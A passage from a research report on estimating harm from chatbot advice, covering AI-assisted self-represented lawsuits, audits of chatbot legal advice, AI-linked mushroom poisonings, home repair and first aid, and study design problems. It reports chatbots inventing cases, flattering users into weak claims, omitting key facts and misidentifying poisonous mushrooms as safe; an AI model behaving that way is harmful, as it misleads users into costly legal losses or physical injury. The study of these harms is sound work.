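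People without lawyers are poorly placed to catch either kind of mistake. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that they can't use the commercial databases lawyers use to look up cases, and that many don't know AI can invent cases. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found no research on whether they can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. The share of unsafe legal answers that people follow (f in the formula) is therefore unknown.

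### More people are suing without a lawyer

For about two decades, people represented themselves in roughly 11% of US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), which covers more than 4.5 million cases, found that the share rose from 11.4% in the 2023 fiscal year to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise across about 2.8 million cases. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards.

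The timing of the increase and the kinds of cases involved suggest that chatbots played a part. The increase is concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was little change in patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise. Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged AI-written text in 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers, who were probably overrepresented.

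Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that other causes could explain the increase. Household debt was rising, and people who can't pay their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. In 2025 the federal government also cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left more people to bring their own cases.

Neither explanation fits the whole pattern. People sued over debts are defendants, but nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs brought about 19,700 cases a year before ChatGPT and about 39,200 in 2025, while the number of self-represented defendants fell. Debt can also lead people to sue, though, for example to stop a foreclosure. The cut in enforcement may have added to the 2025 increase, but it came too late to explain the one in 2024. The share had also been stable through the 2008 financial crisis.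 *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that it stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% in 89 federal districts from 2005 to 2022.

Georgetown Law's doubts about the detector are partly justified. It points out that the benchmark Shah and Levy relied on did not include legal writing. Shah and Levy's own check suggests that false alarms are rare, since the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, but it could still miss a lot of AI text. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors on filings from before ChatGPT and on filings from Charlotin's database, which they could be confident involved AI. They found signs of AI in more than a third of the complaints they examined from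 Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* adds that this figure excludes debt collection cases.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. AI probably caused a good part of it, but how much is unclear.

### Do AI-written complaints fail more often?

Cohen-Sasson tried to find out how people who used AI fared in court. He couldn't ask them, so he looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints by self-represented people, all in civil rights or a broad category called "other statutory" cases. He measured three things:

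1. How much sentence length varied. AI text tends to vary less.
2. How often the complaint used words that are unusually common in AI writing.
3. How varied the vocabulary was. AI text tends to repeat itself less.

Cohen-Sasson ranked every complaint on each measure and flagged those whose average rank was above roughly the 75th percentile. Some people write this way without AI, so a few complaints from before ChatGPT were also flagged. He subtracted the pre-ChatGPT rate and estimated that 13.9% of newer complaints showed signs of AI. This figure covers only complaints written without court forms, because the forms' standard wording hides those signs.

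He then compared flagged and unflagged complaints from after ChatGPT's release, using only cases that had ended:

| Outcome | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear winner | 6.4% | 8.4% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in dismissals, but it could easily explain the difference in wins, because only 47 of the flagged cases had a clear winner, and the plaintiff won three of them. The flagged complaints did no better than the others, even though they contained more legal citations and so looked more professional.

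If AI caused the whole difference in dismissals, it would account for about 30 of the 406 flagged cases. But the flagged cases may have been weaker. Writing a complaint used to take days, which probably put off many people with poor claims. Now a chatbot can draft one in minutes, so more of those people sue. In line with this, 79.4% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before, compared with 70.2% of the other complaints.

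Bad advice can lead people to bring weak cases. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which Cohen-Sasson suggests could make a poor claim seem stronger than it is. Someone who sues because a chatbot wrongly said they would win loses time and, unless the court waives it, a $405 filing fee. Someone whose good claim fails because the chatbot drafted it badly could lose far more. The dismissal figures combine both kinds of case with ones that would have failed anyway.

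Timing may also exaggerate the gap. AI use grew quickly, so the flagged complaints are newer on average, and many of the newest cases are still open. The new cases that have ended are disproportionately those that ended quickly, often in a dismissal. The flag also misses people who used AI only for research or light editing. If some of them are in the comparison group, the true difference between users and non-users could be larger.

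Shah and Levy deal better with timing. They used only cases that were at least 180 days old and looked at what had happened within those 180 days. For self-represented people as a whole, outcomes changed little:

| Outcome within 180 days | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | About 60% | 63% |
| Settled | About 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

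Georgetown Law reads these figures as a slight improvement, since people lost less often and settled more often. But the figures cover everyone without a lawyer, whether or not they used AI, which would dilute any effect of AI. If a third of these people used AI and courts dismissed their cases 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate would rise by 2.5 points, close to the three points in the table. The two studies are therefore compatible, and any harm AI does to the average case is probably modest.

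### What chatbots tell people with legal problems

Court records show what people filed but rarely what a chatbot told them. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots' legal advice directly. The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 65 court cases about people who had gone to a non-lawyer for help with immigration, bankruptcy, a personal injury, a foreclosure or a family dispute. They turned each case into a first-person account with three requests, such as to draft a document or recommend what to do next, and gave these prompts to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026.

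A language model classed 58.4% of the 26,910 answers as the kind of legal advice that courts reserve for lawyers. The share ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and tended to be higher for newer models. The classification is only moderately reliable, since the classifying model's agreement with two human reviewers was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 between the reviewers.

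The 58.4% doesn't measure how often answers were unsafe. In most US states, non-lawyers may explain the law in general terms but may not apply it to someone's situation. If a tenant asks how long they have to answer an eviction notice and a chatbot works out the correct date, that can count as practising law without a licence, even though it might save the tenant's home. The rule is meant to protect people from bad advice, but breaking it doesn't necessarily harm anyone. Escher and colleagues cite research in which most officials who enforce these rules reported few serious injuries to consumers in a given year. That research wasn't about chatbots, which reach far more people than any unlicensed human adviser.

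The better evidence on safety comes from four lawyers, who each read ten of the conversations. They found problems in every area they reviewed:

| Area | What the chatbots did | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents | Didn't ask about neurological injuries | The person claims only for broken bones |
| Injury claims | Suggested too low an opening demand | A smaller settlement |
| Injury claims | Drafted a threat to report the insurer to a regulator | The threat may count as extortion |
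| Foreclosure | Suggested bankruptcy to stop a sale without asking about the person's finances | The owner misses a better option, such as selling the house first |
| Immigration | Listed too few forms for a change of status | The government rejects the application |
| Immigration | Suggested steps that make a migrant more visible to officials | Deportation |

As in the medical tests, many of these harms come from what the chatbots left out. They answered the question without finding out what else mattered. They suggested seeing a lawyer or legal aid group in 81.0% of answers, but less often after the first reply. That suggestion may not help someone who can't afford a lawyer very much.

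The review doesn't show how common dangerous advice is. Escher and colleagues don't say how many conversations contained it, and 40 conversations would be too few to give a precise rate. The lawyers knew they were reading chatbot answers and had no answers from human advisers to compare them with. They approved of some parts of the answers, such as the lists of places to get help.

Real users may get worse answers than the test suggests. Researchers with legal training wrote the accounts from court records, so the key facts were probably easier to find than in a message from someone who has just received an eviction notice. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers describe their problems very differently from how lawyers would, in ways that language models are known to handle badly. The Oxford trial found this problem with medical symptoms, but no similar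 trial seems to exist for law.

### Would people have done better without a chatbot?

The effect of relying on a chatbot depends on whether the person would otherwise have had a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson found that after ChatGPT's release, self-represented plaintiffs filed about 2,270 more cases per quarter, while plaintiffs with lawyers filed about 1,020 fewer. The decline was less than half the size of the increase, and part of it began before ChatGPT, so most of the new self-represented plaintiffs probably wouldn't have had a lawyer. Some may have replaced a lawyer with a chatbot, but many of the rest might not have sued at all.

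A chatbot may help people who would have gone to court without a lawyer anyway. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen "better pleadings" from self-represented litigants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. She has also seen a brief that seemed sensible until she found that it cited nonexistent cases.

Even a low success rate can be worthwhile for people who would not otherwise have sued. In Shah and Levy's data, the number of cases settled within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 per quarter, and the number dismissed rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. If chatbots caused all of that growth, which surely overstates their effect, they led to roughly 500 extra settlements and 1,300 extra dismissals each quarter. If everyone paid the $405 filing fee, the group would break even on fees once the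 average settlement reached about $1,500. Settlements in federal court could well be larger, though some may involve no payment. The calculation leaves out months of stress, any orders to pay the other side's costs, and the defendants' legal bills.

Even if the group as a whole gained, more than twice as many people would have their cases dismissed as would settle. Any gains may also not reach the people who most need help. Among self-represented plaintiffs, the share with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to pay, fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release.

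Chatbots are most likely to do harm when people use them in place of a lawyer or to reopen a dispute that was already over. In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in 2026, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and try to reopen a disability settlement, Bloomberg Law reports. ChatGPT also drafted dozens of her court filings, according to the complaint. If this is true, the insurer probably had to pay lawyers to respond, so the advice may have harmed someone other than the user. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a "person" that can practise law. A win for the insurer wouldn't show that the woman would have been better off without ChatGPT, because the case is about who may practise law.

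### Losses that never reach a court

Many of the worst legal mistakes never lead to a court filing, so counts of filings miss them. If a chatbot tells someone injured at work that they have three years to sue when they have two, they may discover the error after the deadline has passed. If it wrongly tells a tenant that they have no defence, the tenant may move out before the landlord goes to court. Someone who accepts $3,000 on a chatbot's advice for an injury claim worth $20,000 may never learn that the offer was low. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of federal court opinions about AI, makes the general point that opinions cover only disputes that reach a judge and end in a written decision.

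Even when a case reaches court, the record may not mention the chatbot. Someone who ignores a debt lawsuit on a chatbot's advice will usually lose automatically, and the file will show only that they never replied. The studies of federal complaints don't cover such defendants, because plaintiffs write the complaints. The studies also leave out state courts, which handle over 90% of US civil cases, including most evictions, divorces and debt claims.

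Immigration mistakes can be the hardest to undo. Escher and colleagues note that a missed deadline in a deportation case may be irreversible. When an application fails because a form was missing, the failure is recorded in a government file rather than a court opinion, and nobody records who suggested the forms. Immigration lawyers and legal aid offices meet some of these people afterwards. If they routinely asked new clients whether they had followed a chatbot's advice, and kept a copy of the conversation, they could document harms that don't appear in court records.

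## What is known about injuries from chatbot advice at home?

Apart from the man who replaced table salt with bromide, the best-documented cases of people hurt at home after taking AI advice involve eating poisonous mushrooms. Only a few mushroom cases are public, and most accounts come from news outlets rather than doctors. Surveys and small tests cover repairs and first aid, but they provide little evidence of how often a chatbot's advice injures anyone.

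### Mushroom poisonings linked to AI

In the summer of 2026, a family of three from Wuhan, China, picked wild mushrooms that looked like an edible species and checked them with an AI tool before cooking. *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇，9岁男孩生死抢救8天* (2026), an article in the newspaper 长江日报 (Changjiang Daily), reports that the tool identified them as "non-toxic". All three ate the mushrooms and fell ill. The nine-year-old son's liver failed, and he spent eight days in intensive care before he recovered.

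*一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026), from the People's Daily health app (人民日报健康客户端), appears to describe the same case, but it reports only that the tool gave no warning that the mushrooms were poisonous. That could be an omission rather than the wrong answer described in the first account. Neither account names the tool or shows its reply, so it may have been a chatbot or a photo-recognition app.

OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026), a record in the incident monitor, describes someone who used the chatbot Doubao to identify wild mushrooms. Doubao misidentified them but gave explicit warnings. The user ate them anyway and suffered acute kidney failure. Another user, a man in Zhejiang province, went into intensive care in August after eating mushrooms that an AI tool identified as "non-toxic", according to 新浪网's *AI识别野生蘑菇“无毒” 浙江男子吃完进ICU* (2026), a brief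 item on the web portal Sina.

Similar cases predate chatbots. SEJ's *Using AI To Spot Edible Mushrooms Could Kill You* mentions an Oregon family in 2015 and an Ohio man in 2022 who became ill after apps misidentified their mushrooms. It also describes a forager who went to an emergency room because he felt strange after eating mushrooms. The mushrooms were harmless, and doctors attributed his symptoms to a panic attack. If an app had identified the mushrooms as edible, he might have wrongly blamed it for poisoning him.

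Some dangerous chatbot advice is not known to have injured anyone. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group* reports that a chatbot called FungiFriend suggested sautéing a mushroom that accumulates arsenic.

### Did AI cause a surge in France?

The Bordeaux poison centre recorded 211 mushroom poisonings in October 2026, up from 74 a year earlier. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, blames AI for the increase. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, reports only that French specialists suspect AI is to blame. According to Service Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026), a French government page, poison centres found that wrong identifications by phone apps had contributed to some cases.

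AI may well have contributed, but the threefold increase is weak evidence of it. The number of poisonings varies widely from year to year because mushrooms need the right temperature and humidity to grow. *Surveillance saisonnière des intoxications accidentelles par des champignons en France métropolitaine* (2023), a report by the French food and health safety agency ANSES, shows a nearly fourfold rise from 293 cases in October 2018 to 1,157 in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. The national total for September 2026, nearly 500, was about the same as in September 2017.

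People had also become more likely to call. Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c'est grave?»* (2026), an AFP news story, reports that calls of all kinds to the Bordeaux centre rose by 51% in July and August. The head of the Paris centre dates the surge there to 23 July, when Google launched its AI Overviews in France. People mention having consulted Google or ChatGPT in at least half of the calls to his centre. Some apologise for calling about something trivial and explain that the AI frightened them and gave them the centre's number.

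If AI answers lead more people with mild stomach aches to call a poison centre, the count of mushroom poisonings can rise even when no more people are ill. But a 51% increase in calls would only raise the count from 74 cases to about 112, so a good mushroom season, bad advice or both must explain the rest of the rise.

The extra calls could also harm people who never asked a chatbot anything. The Marseille centre has one phone line, which emergency doctors also use when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote, so a doctor could now have to wait behind a caller worried about day-old yoghurt. The centre's head fears grave consequences, but the AFP story doesn't describe any patient harmed this way.

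### What goes into the record

Countries count household injuries largely through calls to poison centres and records from hospital emergency departments. French poison centres record the substance or species, the symptoms, their severity and how likely it is that the exposure caused them. This last rating doesn't cover any advice the person followed. The standard record also has no code for how a forager identified the mushrooms, so in 2022 the centres added a questionnaire for everyone who called with symptoms after eating mushrooms. Staff began using it in mid-October and used earlier files to fill in answers for cases back to July.

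Wild mushrooms that someone had picked accounted for 1,064 meals. For 660 of them, ANSES could establish whether and how anyone had identified the mushrooms before eating them:

| Means of identification | Meals |
|---|---|
| None | 494 |
| Another person | 79 |
| Pharmacist | 31 |
| Book | 26 |
| Phone app | 19 |
| Expert from a mushroom society | 14 |
| Internet | 10 |

(Some people used more than one.) The 19 meals that involved an app made 30 people ill, compared with six people in 2021. Some of that increase may be only because staff had started asking about apps. Nearly all of these meals were eaten before ChatGPT was released, and the apps recognised photographs rather than holding a conversation.

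Even with the questionnaire, only two of the 19 meals have clear evidence that an app misidentified the mushroom. In both, the app had named an edible species and an expert identified a poisonous one. In a third meal, the app had correctly named the clouded agaric, which people can eat if they cook it well. For the other 16, the app's answer, the expert's identification or both were missing.

An app can also identify a mushroom correctly but fail to mention that edible species can make people ill if they are spoiled or undercooked. Experts used photographs to identify the mushrooms in 377 foraged meals and found edible species in 202 of them.

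Hospital systems cover all kinds of accidents, which leaves little room to record whether someone was following a chatbot's advice. The main US system, the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, collects records from a sample of emergency departments. Each record has codes for the diagnosis, the injured body part and the product involved, along with a short description. If a man gets a shock while replacing a socket with ChatGPT's instructions, the record will probably show an electric shock involving a socket. ChatGPT will appear only if he mentions it and someone thinks it worth writing down.

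Statistics on injuries outside work often under-report do-it-yourself electrical jobs, according to WorkSafe Queensland's *New campaign launched targeting DIYers*.

### Repairs, wiring and gas

Asking AI about repairs is fairly common in the UK. In a February 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 23% had used AI to look up instructions for home maintenance or repairs, according to HomeServe's *Over 12 million UK adults rely on AI*. Most of the popular jobs carried little risk of injury, such as fixing a dripping tap or clearing a blocked sink. Only 16% would consider using AI for harder tasks such as installing a light, a thermostat or a socket.

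HomeServe sells repairs, so it benefits if people distrust do-it-yourself advice. But when it put nine questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, its complaints were mainly about style, such as ChatGPT lacking nuance and Gemini being wordy. HomeServe didn't report how many answers could have hurt someone.

People also get hurt doing repairs without a chatbot's advice. *NICEIC highlights dangers of DIY electrical works* (Electrical Contracting News) reports that 30% of UK adults have tried electrical work at home. In another survey, covered in *DANGEROUS DIY* (Electrical Times, 2025), 24% said social media videos had encouraged them to attempt gas or electrical jobs. Without a chatbot, many people would therefore turn to a video rather than an electrician, so a chatbot that tells them to stop and call a professional could prevent injuries.

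Tubefilter's *UK Study* (2014) reports that 6% of more than 2,100 survey respondents had damaged their homes after following do-it-yourself advice from the internet. This figure can't be used to estimate injuries from chatbot advice, because the survey predates chatbots and covers property damage from all kinds of online advice. Electrical Safety First, the charity behind the survey, could now ask the same question about chatbots and add one about injuries.

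Electrical Safety First's *DIY and electrics* describes a 2016 survey in which a third of 1,000 electricians had seen or helped fix mishaps that led to fires, serious shocks or large repair bills. An electrician visits many homes over a career and needs to have seen only one such mishap to answer yes, so the figure doesn't show that they are common.

### First aid, chemicals and preserved food

Two chatbots did well in a small test of first aid. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five written scenarios: a drowning, an animal bite, an opioid overdose, a lightning strike and frostbite. Each model answered each scenario three times, and the answers were scored from 0 (incorrect or unsafe) to 2 (entirely correct). Both models got full marks for recognising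 the problem and choosing the right level of care, and 1.9 to 2.0 for safety. For the first-aid advice itself, Claude scored 2.0 and GPT-4o scored 1.5.

The test collected only 15 answers per model, so it could easily miss a rare but dangerous mistake. Real bystanders are also frightened, may describe the scene badly and have little time to read.

How much a wrong answer matters depends partly on how fast the harm follows and whether anything alerts the user first. These are hypothetical mistakes, not answers that chatbots have given:

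| If someone followed advice to… | Harm starts | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Mix bleach with vinegar | Within minutes, from chlorine gas | A sharp smell |
| Replace a socket without cutting the power | At once | A voltage tester, if they use one |
| Cover the flue of a gas heater | Within minutes or hours, from carbon monoxide | None without an alarm |
| Preserve green beans in boiling water instead of a pressure canner | Often 12 to 36 hours after eating, from botulism | Often none |
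| Eat a death cap mushroom | About 6 to 12 hours after eating | None from a normal-tasting meal |

Delayed harm is harder to avoid than immediate harm, and harder to trace back to a chatbot. Someone who smells chlorine can leave the room and will probably connect the smell with what they have just mixed, but badly preserved beans may be eaten months after the person followed the recipe.

### From a photo to a poisoning

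Most people rarely ask about wild mushrooms, but foragers ask often enough to make it worth tracing how a question could lead to harm. Leduc cites a 2026 study in *npj Science of Food* in which the best model misidentified nearly 15% of mushrooms. If 100,000 people each asked an AI tool to identify a mushroom from a photo, about 15,000 would get a wrong name at that rate.

Most misidentifications of mushrooms may be harmless. Someone who mistakes one edible species for another can still eat it safely, and someone who mistakes an edible species for a poisonous one only misses a meal. If one error in 20 is a poisonous mushroom identified as edible, 750 people get an unsafe answer. If 60% of them eat the mushrooms and all of those fall ill, 450 people are poisoned.

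About 2% of the poisonings in the French data for 2022 were severe (37 of 1,923, including two deaths). At that rate, about nine of the 450 would be severe. The one in 20 and the 60% are both guesses, and the first depends on which mushrooms grow locally. In South Korea, for example, authorities have confirmed only 17% of native mushrooms as edible, according to the OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification* (2026).

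Foragers can usefully check a chatbot's advice only before the meal, for example by showing the mushrooms to a trained pharmacist or a local expert. After eating, they may feel well for 6 to 12 hours. Vomiting and diarrhoea follow, and can ease for a day or two while the poison damages the liver. The Wuhan boy's first liver tests were only mildly abnormal, but one reading then rose overnight from 1.5 times the normal level to ten times, and later to more than 100 times.

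What people would have done without the tool is less clear. In the French data, the mushrooms had not been identified at all in three quarters of the poisonous or badly prepared meals for which this was known. The Wuhan parents said they had years of foraging experience and used AI as an extra precaution, so they might have eaten the same mushrooms anyway. If half of the 450 people would have done so, the advice caused only 225 of the poisonings. The tool may also have prevented some poisonings by correctly warning other foragers off dangerous mushrooms.

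### One more question for callers

A shortage of reports is weak evidence that few people get hurt. Suppose chatbot advice about repairs injured 1,000 people a year. If one injury in 10,000 led to a public report that named the chatbot, about nine years out of ten would have no reports. If one in 100 did, there would be about ten reports a year, and a year without any would be good evidence that fewer than 1,000 people were injured. Nobody knows which reporting rate is closer to the truth.

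Poison centres could learn much more by asking every caller whether they had followed advice from an AI tool before the accident. Many French callers consult Google or ChatGPT afterwards, so a vaguer question would also count people who called because an AI tool advised it. The Paris centre handles about 40,000 poisonings a year. If one caller in 1,000 said yes, that centre alone would have about 40 cases a year to examine.

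Some callers would misunderstand the question, so staff would need to ask those who said yes what the tool had advised and whether they could send the conversation. Staff could easily recognise a wrong answer about bleach in a chat log, whereas ANSES often had no record of what the mushroom app had identified.

The question would show what share of poisonings followed AI advice, and which products and tools were involved. To learn whether AI made poisoning more likely, researchers would also have to ask similar people who had not been poisoned. If 10% of poisoned foragers had relied on a chatbot but only 3% of other foragers had, that would be a reason for concern. If it were 10% in both groups, chatbot use might simply be common among foragers.

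## Why is the harm rate so hard to measure?

To measure a harm rate directly, researchers would need to know what a chatbot advised, what the user did, what happened afterwards and what would have happened without the advice. The chatbot company has a record of the advice, the user knows what they did, and a hospital, bank or court may have a record of the outcome. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Hutnyan (2026) writes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that doctors still know "next to nothing" about patients who use AI for their own health care.

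### Joining chats to medical records

A chatbot company can't see whether a user's chest pain turned out to be a heart attack, and the hospital can't see what the chatbot advised the night before. Privacy law limits what they can share with each other, and neither has much reason to pay for matching the records.

Researchers can get around this by asking users for permission to link their chats to their medical records, as they have already done with web searches. In 2016 and 2017, Asch, Asch and colleagues asked patients for permission to compare their searches with their medical records for *Google search histories of patients presenting to an emergency department*. Roughly half were willing, according to Penn Medicine's *Health-Related Google Searches Doubled in the Week Before Patients' Emergency Department Visits*.

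But many people drop out along the way. *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy* reports that of 844 patients approached, 652 had a Google account, 392 agreed to take part, 255 completed every step and 235, or 28% of those approached, had usable searches. The losses were larger in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), which linked ChatGPT histories to records of paid online work. Of 2,884 eligible people, 767 donated their histories and 425 remained for the linked analysis.

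People who donate their chats differ from other users, which can bias the estimate as well as make it less precise. Among users of the companion chatbot Character.AI, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that those with lower well-being and those who confided more in the chatbot were more likely to donate their chats. Suppose advice has harmed 100 of 10,000 users, and 30% of the harmed users donate their chats but only 15% of the others do. Then 30 of the 1,515 donors will have been harmed, and the harm rate will appear to be about 2% instead of 1%.

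Researchers can sometimes get chatbot data without the company's cooperation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study whose participants used their right under European data-protection law to get a copy of their ChatGPT data, then donated it.

Some privacy proposals would make this research harder. A New Jersey bill would generally stop companies from keeping chat logs for more than two years, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). Some harms, such as a cancer that a chatbot mistook for something harmless, can take longer than that to discover. The U.S. Senate's *Senior Chatbot Protection Act* (2026), which Senators Kelly and Justice introduced in July, could be a bigger obstacle. It would let a company share ordinary conversations if the user agreed, but it has no such exception for the conversations researchers need most, which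 are those about "high-stakes" decisions such as whether to stop a medicine. Users could presumably still download their own chats and donate them.

#### Asking people instead

Asking follow-up questions takes less work than linking records. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) had 13,917 Fitbit users describe their own symptoms to a Google chatbot. The app asked about diagnoses from a clinician at the start and again two weeks later, and 1,228 people reported one. The researchers used these answers to check the chatbot's accuracy. With little extra work, they could also have asked whether the chat had led people to put off seeing a doctor, which would have told them something about harm. But a missing reply is hard to interpret, because the person may be well, busy or too ill to answer.

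Doctors could also ask about AI when a patient arrives. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of research in psychiatry, found that many patients use chatbots but few tell their clinicians. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* suggests asking patients whether chatbots have been important to them in "helpful, unhelpful, or mixed" ways, without demanding to see private conversations. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* has a longer list of interview questions.

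Counting harms from chatbot advice would take a more standardized process than improving treatment does. A hospital would have to ask every patient the same question, such as whether a chatbot had affected when they came in, and store the answers where researchers could search them. If doctors asked only when they suspected bad advice, they would find mostly harm and miss the patients whom a chatbot had sent to hospital in time.

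### People who ask already have a problem

Even perfectly linked records could make chatbots look dangerous when they aren't. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are ill this month. Chatbots don't affect anyone's health there, but 60% of the ill use one, compared with 20% of the healthy. The hospital admits 5% of the ill and 0.5% of the healthy, whether or not they used a chatbot.

| | Chatbot users | Everyone else |
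|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1,200 | 800 |
| Healthy | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Admitted to hospital | 68 | 72 |
| Share admitted | 2.4% | 1.0% |

Chatbot users could be more than twice as likely as other people to end up in hospital even if chatbots harmed nobody, because illness leads people both to chatbots and to hospitals. This kind of confounding also affects financial and legal advice. Debt leads people both to ask about money and to miss payments, and people who ask about the law often have a dispute they were likely to lose anyway.

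In this town, comparing ill users with ill non-users would solve the problem, because the hospital admits 5% of both. But real records rarely show how ill someone was when they asked the chatbot. Confounding can also hide harm. In the United States, people with high incomes are more likely to ask chatbots about health, and they tend to be healthier.

#### Giving access at random

Random assignment removes confounding because it makes the groups equally ill, on average, at the start. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot and measured their health spending and later outpatient visits. Both leave records, so such a study doesn't have to rely on patients' memories.

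Some people offered a chatbot won't use it, and some in the other group will use ChatGPT at home. Suppose 70% of the people offered a chatbot use one, compared with 30% of the others, and delayed visits are 2 percentage points more common in the group that got the offer. Dividing 2 points by 0.4, the difference in use, gives an increase of 5 percentage points among people who used a chatbot only because of the offer. This calculation is valid only if the offer affects visits solely through chatbot use. *Directional AI Advice* used the same kind of correction for its spending estimates.

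Researchers can't keep a control group away from chatbots for a year, but they could give a random half of the participants a free subscription and compare the two groups. Breda and colleagues gave everyone a chatbot and randomised only the version. They could therefore show that versions that interviewed users about their symptoms were more accurate, but not whether any version left people better off than they would have been without a chatbot.

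#### Using launch dates

Companies often release a product in some countries before others, which creates a natural experiment. The petition site Change.org released an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before it did in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared how petitions changed in those three countries and in Australia over the same weeks.

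The same method could test whether Google's AI Overviews, which reached France on 23 July 2026, changed the number of serious poisonings there. If serious cases rose by 12% in France and by 5% in a neighbouring country where the feature's availability hadn't changed, the launch might explain the 7-point difference. But a good mushroom season in only one country could affect poisonings there, which would make the comparison unreliable. A harm that affects few people could also be too small to detect in national statistics.

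#### Comparing chatbots with web search

The Oxford trial compared chatbots with people's usual sources, mostly search engines and the NHS website. That comparison suits someone who would otherwise have searched the web, but not someone who would have phoned a nurse.

Search companies are well placed to run a larger version. They could randomly hide the AI summary from some people who search for a symptom, then ask everyone two weeks later whether they had seen a doctor and how they were. This would measure the summary's effect on people with real symptoms, including those who don't think of themselves as AI users.

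### Rare harms need very large studies

A study that finds no harm can still miss a lot of it. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm among n people is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so rates up to about 3/n are still reasonably compatible with seeing no harm (3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

No one in the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues reported exposure to harmful or distressing content. With 2,302 participants, the upper limit on the rate of reported exposure is 3 ÷ 2,302, or 0.13%. Among the 200 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week, 0.13% would be about 260,000 people. The limit for ChatGPT could be higher, because the trial screened every answer.

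Comparing two groups takes far more people. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates in the two groups. The 7.85 reflects the conventional 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't real and 80% chance of finding one that is. For a rise from 1 to 2 harms per 1,000 people, the part in square brackets is 0.002995 and the squared difference is 0.000001, so each group needs about 23,500 people.

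| Rise in harm | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 per 100 | 2,300 |
| From 1 to 2 per 1,000 | 23,500 |
| From 1 to 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 |

Even these numbers hold only if everyone in one group uses a chatbot and nobody in the other does. If 70% of one group and 30% of the other used one, as in the earlier example, the harm rates would be 1.7 and 1.3 per 1,000, and each group would need about 147,000 people. The UK trial had 2,302 people in total, and the study by Breda and colleagues had 13,917 across five groups.

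The best way to reduce the number of participants a study needs is to recruit people who are more likely to be harmed. If researchers recruited only people with new chest pain, harm might be ten times as common and a few thousand participants could be enough, but the result would apply only to similar people. Researchers can also count something more frequent than injury, such as delays in seeking care, but they would then need to find out how often a delay leads to injury.

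### When the grader makes mistakes

An LLM judge can check 100,000 conversations for unsafe answers more cheaply than any clinic could, but the rarer those answers are, the more the judge's false alarms distort the measured rate.

Take a judge that catches 90% of unsafe conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of safe ones (its specificity). If 1% of 10,000 conversations are unsafe, it produces these results:

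| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 5.85% of conversations, almost six times the true rate, and only 90 of the 585 flags (15%) are right.

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can undo the damage. The flagged share is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

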